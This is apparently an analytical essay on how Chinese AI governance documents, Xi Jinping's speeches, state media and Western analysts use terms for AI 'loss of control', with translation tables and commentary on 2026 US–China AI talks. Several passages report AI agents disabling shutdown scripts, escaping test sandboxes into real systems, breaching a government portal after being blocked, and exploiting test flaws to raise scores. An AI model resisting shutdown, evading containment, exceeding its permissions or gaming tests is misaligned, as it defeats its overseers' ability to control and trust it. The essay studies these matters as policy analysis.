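- Some tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, and broke into real systems outside it.

The third case resembles a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. CNA attributes the intrusion to escaped agents from the American company OpenAI. It also reports that researchers found that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around a sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute.

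The item and its box do not use the word 失控, although they describe behaviour that many readers would call loss of control. TC260 concludes that such cases challenge 可控性 (controllability), 可中断性 (ke zhongduanxing, "interruptibility") and the reliability of safety tests. In control engineering terms, a model that disables its own shutdown script has removed one of the inputs through which people could steer it.

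Officials at the regulator do connect these cases with control. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five security challenges from AI. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, one was that recent incidents had shown the risk of advanced models "losing control". She meant models that had escaped their test environments and entered real systems without permission.

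For now, this is still the ordinary sense, because the failures were bounded and people could respond to them. But it is closer to the catastrophic sense than a wandering warehouse robot is, because an agent that resists shutdown and takes outside resources is already doing some of what AI does in the escape scenario. In another item, TC260 warns that agents pursuing a legitimate task may form an intention to attack on their own initiative, which in serious cases could cause large-scale cyber incidents without warning.

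### Catastrophic risks and self-acceleration

Two passages in 3.0 address the largest dangers without using shikong. One, in the introduction to its principles, includes a commitment to study 灾难性风险 (zainanxing fengxian, "catastrophic risks") from AI and develop consensus norms for dealing with them. The corresponding list in 1.0 did not include this commitment.

The drafters explicitly promise research on norms, but no limit on what anyone may build. They do not define "catastrophic" there, so the term could cover a terrorist's biological weapon as well as AI that escapes. In the same sentence, they describe promoting AI innovation as the 第一要务 (diyi yaowu, "first priority"), and preventing and defusing risks as the starting point and purpose of their work.

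The other passage, in the preface, says that AI already shows signs of 自加速 (zijiasu, "self-acceleration"), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. If each AI system helps design a better one, progress could become faster with each round. The passage asks whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and 掌控 (zhangkong, "have in hand"), and calls for attention and vigilance.

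In this passage, the development of AI as a whole might escape control, while the escape scenario in 2.0 was about AI seizing resources and power. 2.0 also could not rule out a sudden leap in the future, whereas 3.0 describes an acceleration that has already begun to appear. The passage names no harm, and the vigilance it calls for is a weak remedy. Still, it is better evidence of current concern than 安全可控 in the next paragraph of the preface, because it responds to a recent development for which the drafters had no stock phrase.

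### Did principle 1.5 become narrower?

Principle 1.5 has the same title in Framework 2.0 and 3.0, but most of the text beneath it is different. Framework 2.0 warns of shikong risks that threaten human survival and development. The text in 3.0 begins with 智能体行为失控等突出风险 ("prominent risks such as agent behaviour going out of control") and no longer mentions survival.

TC260 kept its concern about human survival but moved it to principle 1.1, which applies to all AI risks. Under that principle, TC260 promises timely measures against risks that harm the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The corresponding list in version 1.0 covered only the first three.

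The wording about survival became weaker when it moved. Version 2.0 linked survival directly to shikong and used the verb 严防 (yanfang, "strictly guard against"). Principle 1.1 refers only to "risks", which could come from an engineered virus as easily as from AI acting by itself, and its phrase "take timely measures" was already used in version 1.0 for much smaller harms. Principle 1.5, read alone, now conveys a narrower idea of shikong than a year earlier.

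But the word 等 ("such as") leaves the list open, and "prominent" may mean only that agents are currently the most pressing problem. The principle also still ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Xi Jinping used much the same words in July 2026, and few drafters would have deleted them two months later. This clause is therefore weaker evidence than the parts that the drafters rewrote.

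Together with the passages on catastrophic risks and self-acceleration, these changes suggest that the drafters narrowed principle 1.5's treatment of shikong but did not become less worried about the largest dangers. The most likely reason for the narrowing is the incidents of 2026. The drafters revise their guidance every year, so they had good reason to put first the problems companies faced that summer. Since the new text also calls for international consensus, they may also have thought that governments would agree more easily about agents than about human extinction, but this is a guess.

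The new principle 1.5 also calls for action against abuse and malicious use. Human misuse and misbehaving machines therefore appear together under shikong, as they do in the weapons heading in 2.0.

An inherited phrase may stay in use after the framework drops it. Principle 1.5 of version 2.0 included the wish for AI to develop in a way that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Version 3.0 omits the phrase, but 央广网 used it in its report on the new version. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also used it the day after the release.

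### TC260's English

Each edition comes with an English version from TC260, so the oddities in the English did not come from foreign translators. The table's English for version 2.0 is from Tsinghua CISS, which attributes it to the Framework.

| Chinese | Edition | English | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 失控 (of a system) | 1.0 | "loss of control" | One fault in a list sounds like a major event |
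| 脱离控制 | 1.0 | "becoming uncontrollable" | The idea of breaking away disappears |
| 失控风险 (threatening human survival) | 2.0 | "uncontrolled risks" | The risks are out of control, instead of the AI |
| 人工智能失控事件 ("AI shikong incidents") | 2.0 | "incidents where AI loses control" | AI seems to have been in control beforehand |
| 技术失控风险 | 2.0 | "risk of loss of control" | "Technical" is missing |
| 脱离人类控制 | 2.0 | "loss of human control" | Close, but less vivid |
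| 防范失控 | 3.0 | "preventing loss of control" | Close; both leave out the controller |

"Uncontrolled risks" is the most misleading of these. 失控风险 in that sentence means the risk that AI will go out of control, whereas "uncontrolled risks" are risks that nobody is managing, which could include a leaking pipe in a data centre. An English reader who skipped the rest of the sentence could miss one of the strongest statements in the second edition. In China Daily, Jiang paraphrases Hong using "runaway risks", which is more dramatic but also makes the adjective describe the risks instead of the AI.

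In the English edition of 1.0, "loss of control" translates the third item in a list, after a system that slows down and one that stops. A reader who searches for the phrase will find this milder passage but miss the escape scenario, whose heading TC260 translated as "becoming uncontrollable". Counting "loss of control" in the English editions would therefore be a poor way to measure how much the drafters worried about catastrophe.

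The English contents page of 3.0 also translates one Chinese term in two ways. 衍生 (yansheng, "derivative"), the category that includes escape from human control, is "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. "Secondary" can suggest that these risks matter less, which the Chinese word does not. The title of principle 1.1 translates anquan as "safety", though the harms listed under it include damage to national security. The contents page also misspells "management", so some of these choices may be due to haste.

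### Rules for AI agents

The government had addressed agents before 3.0 appeared. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued 《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》, "implementing opinions" on the regulated use and innovative development of agents. According to Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, this is a policy document that divides the risks into those within agents, those from their supply chains and those from their use.

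CNA reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, but gives the phrase only in English. "Operational" could translate 运行 (yunxing, "running"), used for a system at work, or 操作 (caozuo, "operating"), used for the person or program that handles the system. Lawyers writing in Mondaq use 行为失控 ("behaviour out of control") in their own description of the risks. This is close to the wording of 3.0 but does not show which term the policy uses.

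Even without the original term, the policy's remedies make clear that it uses "loss of control" in the ordinary sense. Users should know what an agent decides by itself, and should keep the final decision. Developers must become better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. If a company's agent started paying invoices twice, for example, the developer should be able to notice this, halt the payments and restore the accounts. Requiring recovery would make no sense if "loss of control" meant that control was gone for good.

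Under an appendix to 3.0, as OhmyNews summarises it, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and clear away any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff, from hiring to departure. It also resembles community corrections, because a forgotten process that still has valid credentials is like a person who has slipped out of supervision, whether or not it has done any damage.

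China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to CNA. The Framework, by contrast, is advisory. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety research group Concordia AI, says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

Drafters of a mandatory standard will find it harder to leave shikong undefined, and will need something like the numbers in the annex on battery runaway. For agents, they could count any action outside an agent's permissions as shikong, or only a failure to stop within a set time after a shutdown order. The first test would catch many trivial errors, while the second would miss an agent that does great damage before anyone notices but stops when ordered to.

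## What do Chinese leaders and state media mean by AI getting out of control?

Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders use much of the Framework's vocabulary and have even less reason than its drafters to define it. But their wording varies slightly between occasions, and comparing the versions helps to show which phrases a speaker inherited and which someone chose to add.

### From "controllable" to "under human control"

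The formula 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, kekao, kekong, "safe, reliable, controllable") was already in the national AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. The plan warns that AI might change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. None of these risks involves a machine that resists its operators. The plan aims to reduce them as far as possible and 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI". The adjectives describe 发展 (fazhan, "development"), so the phrase is about how a technology and an industry grow.

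Xi used the formula at a Politburo study session on 31 October 2018 but dropped 发展 ("development"), so AI itself had to be controllable. He asked officials to study and prevent potential risks, and to protect the people's interests and national security. He also wanted China to hold the key AI technologies "firmly in its own hands" (牢牢掌握在自己手里), which again reflects the concern about foreign suppliers.

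The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi said that AI brought risks China had never faced before, and called for laws, ethical rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He then repeated the 2018 formula word for word, but the remedies had shifted from studying potential risks to preparing for things to go wrong. In the same speech he called for 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") AI hardware and software, so he used kekong both for how AI behaves and for who can cut off its supply of them.

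None of these three statements specifies who should control AI. An expert committee set up by the science ministry did so in the ethical norms it issued in September 2021, which required AI to be 始终处于人类控制之下 (shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia, "always under human control"). The committee said that people have the right to refuse an AI service, and to break off an interaction or stop an AI system at any time. In this early use, the phrase was about a person's freedom to switch an AI system off.

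China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at a forum in Beijing in October 2023, added a demand for human control to the older formula. It calls for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, and that always remains under human control. The last demand is more specific than "controllable" because it names humans as the controller. It is also stricter because it requires people to actually be in control, not just able to take control. The word 始终 ("always", literally "from beginning to end") rules out even a short lapse.

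人类 (renlei) means humankind, which doesn't specify who has control. It could be the user who stops a program, the company that withdraws it or the state that bans it. An AI agent that obeys a thief's order to empty a bank account is also under human control throughout. Xi therefore needs separate words for misuse, and in his 2026 speeches he usually adds 滥用恶用 (lanyong eyong, "abuse and malicious use").

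### Xi's Shanghai speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that used both phrases and the word shikong (失控). Xinhua's full Chinese text contains 失控 once, 可控 twice and 控制 once.

He made four recommendations, on open innovation, risk, respect for different civilisations and global governance. The one on risk is headed 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, "strengthen risk awareness and ensure AI is safe and controllable". In it, he said AI should be a "trustworthy tool" (可信工具, kexin gongju) for humanity. Governments should take its inherent and derivative risks seriously and build the systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response that Xi had described to the Politburo. They should also prevent abuse and malicious use, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

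The official English text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), translates 安全可控 as "secure and controllable", a phrase foreign companies know from China's procurement rules. The translation has some basis, because Xi ends the same paragraph by opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. He uses 安全 first for AI that behaves properly and then for the security of states.

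Xi then says that China keeps improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控. He compares AI to a 千里马 (qianlima), a horse that can run a thousand li, or about 500 kilometres, in a day, and says it should run both fast and steadily (既跑得快又跑得稳). Chinese writers traditionally use this horse as an image of rare talent that needs someone to recognise it. They also have a stock image for things out of control, 脱缰野马 (tuojiang yema), a wild horse that has slipped its reins. Xi's choice of the valuable horse suggests that AI should be put to use, not only kept safe.

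In his closing remarks, he says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must set its direction toward good, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures to guard against shikong (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). He describes AI's speed as 一日千里 ("a thousand li in a day"), which continues the image of the horse.

Xi doesn't say who would lose control or what harm would follow. He seems to mean AI in general, since the sentence is about its rapid advance. His remedy is vague, but 完善 (wanshan, "improve" or "perfect") implies that some measures already exist, and 及时 ("promptly") implies that they could fall behind. On the plainest reading, shikong means that the technology gets ahead of the people regulating it, which could begin with small failures and lead to something much worse.

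There is some evidence that Xi also had the catastrophic sense in mind. Early in the speech he asks how humans should get along with machines that have begun to think. His terms also resemble those in the fifth principle of Framework 2.0, which combines trustworthy use, guarding against shikong and lasting human control, and refers to risks that threaten human survival. If Xi's speechwriters took the terms from there, they knew what the regulators meant by them.

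But Xi left out the reference to survival. The specific harms he mentioned were milder. He said that AI could erode the diversity of the world's civilisations and that unequal access to it could create new historical injustice. The speech is compatible with the catastrophic sense, but a listener who didn't know the Framework would have had little reason to think of extinction.

That day, CCTV News, part of the state broadcaster, put "always under human control" in its headline, while *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, used the fast horse metaphor in its own. A foreign reader's idea of what worried Xi, or whether anything did, would have depended on which headline they saw.

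### How state media widen the word

Two days later, four reporters from Xinhua, the state news agency, explained Xi's passage on risk in a commentary. They warned against looking only at AI's benefits and gave three examples of its dangers. Biased algorithms may widen the digital divide, "information cocoons" (信息茧房, xinxi jianfang) can shut people inside a narrow range of views, and misuse of data can invade privacy and endanger security.

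A few lines later the reporters write that China acts to prevent 人工智能技术失控反噬人类福祉, "AI technology going out of control and turning on human well-being". The verb 反噬 (fanshi, literally "bite back") suggests an animal that attacks its owner. The word is dramatic, but the harm described is to well-being (福祉, fuzhi), not survival. The reporters don't say outright that a biased algorithm is shikong, but bias, information cocoons and misused data are the only harms they name in that passage, and so the only clues to what out-of-control AI would do.

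The reporters treat human control similarly. Under a subheading quoting Xi's phrase, they cite the revised Cybersecurity Law, which now covers AI; special rules for generative AI and "deep synthesis" (the technology behind deepfakes); and ethics standards. A rule requiring a company to label a fake video helps people hold the company responsible. Here "human control" mostly means that human institutions have written rules for the technology. The reporters also promise that this isn't meant to put shackles (枷锁, jiasuo) on AI's development.

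A state television broadcast shows even more clearly why searching for one word can mislead. On 5 October 2026 CCTV's *World Weekly* covered a report by the American network CNN that an AI system had misled the United States military about a merchant ship. An analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear material, and American forces were preparing to board when an officer checked the report. In the Chinese translation of the CNN reporter's remarks, this might have led to 事态失控 (shitai shikong, "the course of events going out of control"). Here shikong refers to a confrontation between people that the AI's factual mistake might have caused, not to the AI itself.

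The same programme covers an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data in June. When security measures blocked it, the agent found a way into a government data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. CCTV's heading for this is AI"越界" (yuejie, "crossing the line"). Many English-speaking safety researchers would call the agent's behaviour a loss of control, and few would use that term for the misread cargo. CCTV does the opposite, using "loss of control" for the cargo and "crossing the line" for the agent.

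The programme does discuss catastrophe. Its narrator compares the threat from AI to that from nuclear weapons, which could threaten human survival without guankong, and says that some people consider AI the harder problem. It also shows Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, saying that no country wants AI to take over. None of these passages contains the word shikong.

### Three warnings in September

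On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to pace frontier AI, the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* attacked the company in an editorial. According to CNA, the editorial argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise "trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control in global AI development". In this usage, the worldwide development of AI might go out of control, and the American companies and officials who want to exclude China would be to blame.

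The argument is partly reasonable, because if Chinese and American laboratories can't share what they learn about failures, each may have to repeat the other's mistakes. "Trial-and-error costs" suggests this kind of wasteful, disorderly development more than machines overpowering their makers. Xinhua's July commentary had made a similar point without using the word shikong, saying that artificial technological barriers would only widen gaps and increase risk. But the phrase also let the newspaper blame Anthropic's own proposals for a danger that Anthropic was warning about.

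Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article about American models the same day. According to CNA, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of systems that might seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. CNA does not report him saying anything about AI going out of control.

Chen's fear doesn't depend on AI escaping human control. If a model found a weakness in a Chinese power grid because an American agency told it to, it would be under firm human control, but Chen would object to who controlled it. The model would still fail the test that procurement officials apply, because nobody in China could steer it. Chen's article is about anquan in the sense of security, so it would be a mistake to quote it as evidence that Beijing fears runaway AI.

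On 15 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about a different fear, that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, had warned that people who build advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. According to ETV Bharat, Guo answered that AI was developing "at an incredible speed", which made it more important to develop it for good, calibrate regulation, and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control".

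These are the clauses of Xi's closing sentence from July, in the same order, so Guo's Chinese was almost certainly 防范失控. Guo also repeated two other lines from the July speech, calling AI the shared wisdom and asset of all humanity and promising that it would be safe, reliable and controllable. Of the three statements, his comes closest to the fear that AI systems themselves will escape control, because of the question he was answering. But he didn't say whether he thought Coxon or Hubinger was right, and because he was repeating Xi's words, his answer reveals little about how his ministry rates the danger.

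He added only one pointed remark, that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. CNA reports that the day before, he had criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" in response to the same American debate. Guo could therefore agree that countries should guard against AI going out of control while objecting to the Americans warning about it most loudly.

### Washington and Shenzhen

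Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the summit, American treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed unruly agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. He was describing limited incidents that one government might need to explain quickly to the other.

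The table compares what the two sides said about control from then until November.

| Occasion | Wording | What humans or governments would control |
|---|---|---|
| White House talks, 24 September, Chinese account | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 ("maintain human guankong over AI technology") | AI technology |
| Xi's remarks at the White House, 24 September | Development of AI "always under human control" | The development of AI |
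| American fact sheet, 25 September | "Risks and benefits"; "SI incidents" | Not mentioned |
| Bessent in a speech, November | "Keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" | The technology |
| Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, 19 November, Chinese account | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control") | AI |
| Bessent on the Shenzhen meeting | Humans "always … involved in any military decisions" | Military decisions |
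| Trump at the Shenzhen summit, 19 November | Against anything "to control or stifle SI" | AI companies and their products, through regulation |

At the Washington talks, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they didn't agree on any statement about control. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) has nearly the same wording. The main difference is that the fact sheet uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which President Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, while Xinhua uses "artificial intelligence". Arab48 notes that the American document doesn't specify which incidents the channel is for.

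The sentences about human control were Xi's own. Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks uses guankong, the word for administrative control by an authority, and identifies humans as the controllers and the technology as what they control. In his spoken remarks that day, Xi said that the *development* of AI should always be under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Russian agency Interfax similarly reports him saying that "this process" must stay under human control. These reports are a reason to doubt that guankong marks a deliberate move away from the kongzhi of his July speech and toward regulation by licensing and inspection.

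The difference could matter, because people might keep control of AI development by deciding which systems to build, yet lose control of one system after its release. But Xi's wording in November suggests that he wasn't drawing such fine distinctions. In September he wanted AI under 管控 and the two countries' differences to be 可控 (controllable). In Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, AI is under 控制 again, and the differences need "constructive" 管控. The words had more or less swapped in two months, with no sign of a new policy on either subject.

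Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too, AFP reports. Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang had used the brake metaphor for the opposite purpose at Davos in January 2025, when he said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless he trusts the brakes.

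Bessent's language was closer to Xi's. In November he told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also described a direct channel for each side to warn the other of serious incidents. These exchanges had not yet happened, and according to the Korea Times, the next round promised for November might simply be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of that meeting doesn't mention a separate session on AI.

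After Shenzhen, the two governments described human control differently. Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told the American channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that SI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Bessent's version is narrower because it covers only military decisions. It is also weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's plan without understanding it is involved but not in control.

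The military version dates back at least to November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump may have discussed both subjects in Shenzhen, and each government may have publicised the part it valued more. According to HuffPost Greece, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least minimal guardrails for AI but hadn't gone into definitions.

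Trump used "control" in a different sense in Shenzhen. He told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that SI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, but he opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence'* (2026). Xi means that humans control AI so that it serves them, while Trump in this speech meant government control that holds back the people who build AI. Yet within days he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out reasonable rules together, as the Taiwanese *United Daily News* reports.

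In September, Xinhua used 人工智能 (rengong zhineng, "artificial intelligence") when reporting Trump's remarks. In November it switched to 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng, "superintelligence"), reporting that he had proposed cooperation in farm products, energy and 超级智能, while Xi, in the same report, still spoke of 人工智能. Many AI safety writers use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, but here it is Trump's name for AI in general, listed after farm products and energy. Its use is therefore no evidence that either side was discussing such a machine.

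### What a speech can show about priorities

Xi raised human control of AI at an international conference in July, at the White House in September and with Trump again in November, when the two also had to make time for Taiwan, tariffs and drugs. He could easily have left it out. Repeating it to a president who opposed new restrictions suggests that he wanted it on the agenda, though it also let him appear the more responsible of the two.

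In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years, regional centres for cooperation on AI applications, and a weather warning system called Mazu in 30 countries. But he gave no number, deadline or responsible department for the measures against shikong. The comparison is a little unfair, since leaders use international conferences to make offers to other countries and seldom announce domestic regulations there. Still, the details of the measures against shikong have to come from the regulators.

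Xi's speeches can't show how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or what he would give up to prevent one. A leader who put the chance at one in ten and another who put it at one in ten thousand could both call for AI to remain under human control, and neither would want to announce the figure. Decisions that required a sacrifice are better evidence of what he would give up. CNA reports that in 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI. But since early 2026 the government has been pushing companies to put AI into every industry, and it has not asked its leading laboratories to slow down.

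## Have Western readers misread these passages, and in which direction?

Western writers have misread Chinese passages on AI in both directions, sometimes within one article. Some take language about ordinary risks, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, as a sign that Beijing fears catastrophe. Others take passages about how AI behaves, or even about human survival, to be about political control or producing technology in China. Both mistakes are easy to make because shikong can describe a loss of control of any size, and kekong ("controllable") doesn't specify who is in control.

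It is true that "China lists loss of control among the risks of AI agents", but the phrase may refer to something as minor as an agent paying an invoice twice. Whether the quotation is good evidence therefore depends on what a writer is trying to prove with it.

### Carnegie on Framework 2.0

In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote that Framework 2.0 offered "a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks" than the first edition. They correctly read the weapons heading, whose "loss of control" over knowledge and capabilities could easily mislead an English reader. They explain that TC260 is worried about terrorists obtaining dangerous knowledge through AI, and they cite its remedy of keeping sensitive material out of the training data. They treat loss of human control as a separate subject, as the Chinese text does.

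Their evidence about human control is weaker. They write that an appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control "at the top of the list", but the principle they quote is that developers should build in human control at critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". A hospital could meet this requirement by having a doctor confirm each diagnosis. They also cite "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker cuts off an electric current, and stock exchanges use the same term for a pause in trading. Both measures suit a system that people can still stop rather than one that has escaped their control.

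Carnegie's conclusion still holds, because a passage Carnegie doesn't quote supports it better than the appendix does. That passage, the principle on guarding against shikong risks that threaten human survival, is the clearest statement about catastrophic risk in the second edition. A Chinese expert, Hong Yanqing, had also read the document this way before Carnegie did. Hong wrote in an explainer that the Framework had brought "existential risks" into policy, and gave as examples weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

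The Framework's intended audience is another reason to take it seriously. Sheehan and Singer argue that TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and companies. TC260 released the second edition during China's Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations meetings the following week. Within four months of releasing the first edition, it had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry out the Framework, and ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The official English translation and TC260's statement that it wrote version 1.0 to implement Xi's global initiative suggest a foreign audience. But if TC260 had wanted only to impress foreigners, it would have had little reason to start on the standards.

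Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the document and don't claim that catastrophe comes first. They say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they judge that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

### MIRI's "promising signals"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In July 2026, its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collected Chinese statements to show that China wants to coordinate with other countries. Most of the quotations support that claim, but fewer show that Chinese leaders expect AI to escape.

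MIRI writes that Xi, in his Shanghai speech, "warned that AI could escape human control". It then quotes his sentence on measures to "forestall loss of control", with an ellipsis in the middle. In the Chinese, the clauses before 防范失控 (fangfan shikong, "guard against shikong") are about steering AI toward good and judging how far to regulate it. Without them, the sentence sounds more like a warning about machines escaping control and less like one about regulators falling behind. MIRI's other quotation from the speech, that AI must be "always under human control", supports its reading better because the Chinese there names humans as the controller.

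In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date and says the words in such speeches are "always chosen very carefully", which is a good reason to quote the whole sentence.

MIRI also quotes Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino". MIRI fairly defines the term as a "blatant, severe, and ignored threat", but Chinese writers use 灰犀牛 (huixiniu, "grey rhino") for quite modest dangers. Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, applies it to threats that build up gradually in plain view, such as the narrow feeds of social media and racial bias in facial recognition. Ding was asking for common rules at the United Nations, so the quotation is evidence that China wants to coordinate, but not that he fears runaway machines.

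Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, offers better evidence. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that the world must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", which is almost certainly 脱缰野马 (tuojiang yema). The image alone is weak evidence, since Chinese writers also use it for house prices. But Zhang went on to name humans as the controller, to demand that "autonomous machine killing" never occur, and to ask that mankind be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A machine that kills on its own is a much graver danger than a faulty warehouse robot, though Zhang's remedy still assumes that the stop button would work.

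MIRI overlooked stronger evidence in a document it cites. It quotes a general passage on safe and "human-centric" AI from the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at a British summit in November 2023. The same declaration refers to problems of control and to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China accepted that wording in English, so this evidence does not depend on what shikong means.

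The catastrophic sense is clearest among the scientists. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI risked "causing the extinction of humankind", and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has called for attention to "existential risks" and expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. These statements can't be read in the ordinary sense. MIRI says that a third scientist, Xue Lan, shares the concern about superhuman AI, but it quotes him only as complaining that international agreements on AI are fragmented.

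All three help to lead a body that MIRI calls China's own AI safety institute. Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest described its origins in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The body's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network". The English name moves safety ahead of development, which gives foreign readers a slightly different idea of the body's priorities.

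The scientists' statements are weaker evidence about the government. Zeng has advised official bodies, but he is giving his own view when he says that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants.

### Two versions of a Reuters report

On 14 September 2026 The Straits Times printed a Reuters report on how China was preparing for AI that escapes human control. The report's central claim is that the Chinese authorities consider this possibility "serious enough to plan for", and it gives eight main pieces of evidence.

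| Evidence | What it concerns | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape scenario in the 2024 framework | 脱离控制 ("breaking away from control"); AI competes with humans for control | Yes |
| The 2025 framework | A sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle on shikong | Yes |
| Expert commentary on the CAC's website | Human survival; "AI breaking loose" | Yes, though it gives an expert's view |
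| Xi's July speech | AI "always" under human control | Partly; Xi describes no escape |
| May 2026 policy on agents | "Operational loss of control", beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities | No; developers must be able to recover |
| Chen Yixin's essay | American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure | No |
| Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry, August | Faster research into broader AI laws | No |
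| Sun Lei, a diplomat at the United Nations, September | Military AI, miscalculation and an arms race | No |

Three of the examples are sound, and they are enough to establish the claim if "plan for" means little more than writing the scenario down. The Framework offers few substantial remedies for it. The other items are real Chinese concerns, and Reuters puts most of them under separate subheadings. But they all appear in an article about AI escaping human control, so a hurried reader will count eight pieces of evidence where there are three or four.

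Reuters is most misleading where it links the Framework to the agent policy. It writes that China has begun "turning those principles into more specific rules" for agents, and then lists "operational loss of control". The article therefore uses "loss of control" for a threat to human survival and, a few paragraphs later, for a fault that a developer must be able to reverse.

CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, published a version with much of the same text under the same headline. It kept the sentence about planning but added the heading "Beijing sees AI as manageable risk, not an extinction event". It also added that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as governable through technical standards, regulation and state oversight. CNA's version does not include Xi's demand for human control, which had its own subheading in the Straits Times.

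The two versions share most of their facts but leave opposite impressions. The Chinese sources support "manageable" much better than "not an extinction event", since officials very often call for AI to be kekong. CNA quotes no official who says AI is not an extinction event, and later in the article it reports the commentary about shikong risks that threaten human survival and development.

The heading also presents two separate judgements as alternatives. People may be able to manage a risk that could cause extinction if they failed. Governments have managed the risk of nuclear war for decades, though such a war could kill a large part of humanity. Similarly, an official can call AI controllable and still believe that losing control of it would cause human extinction.

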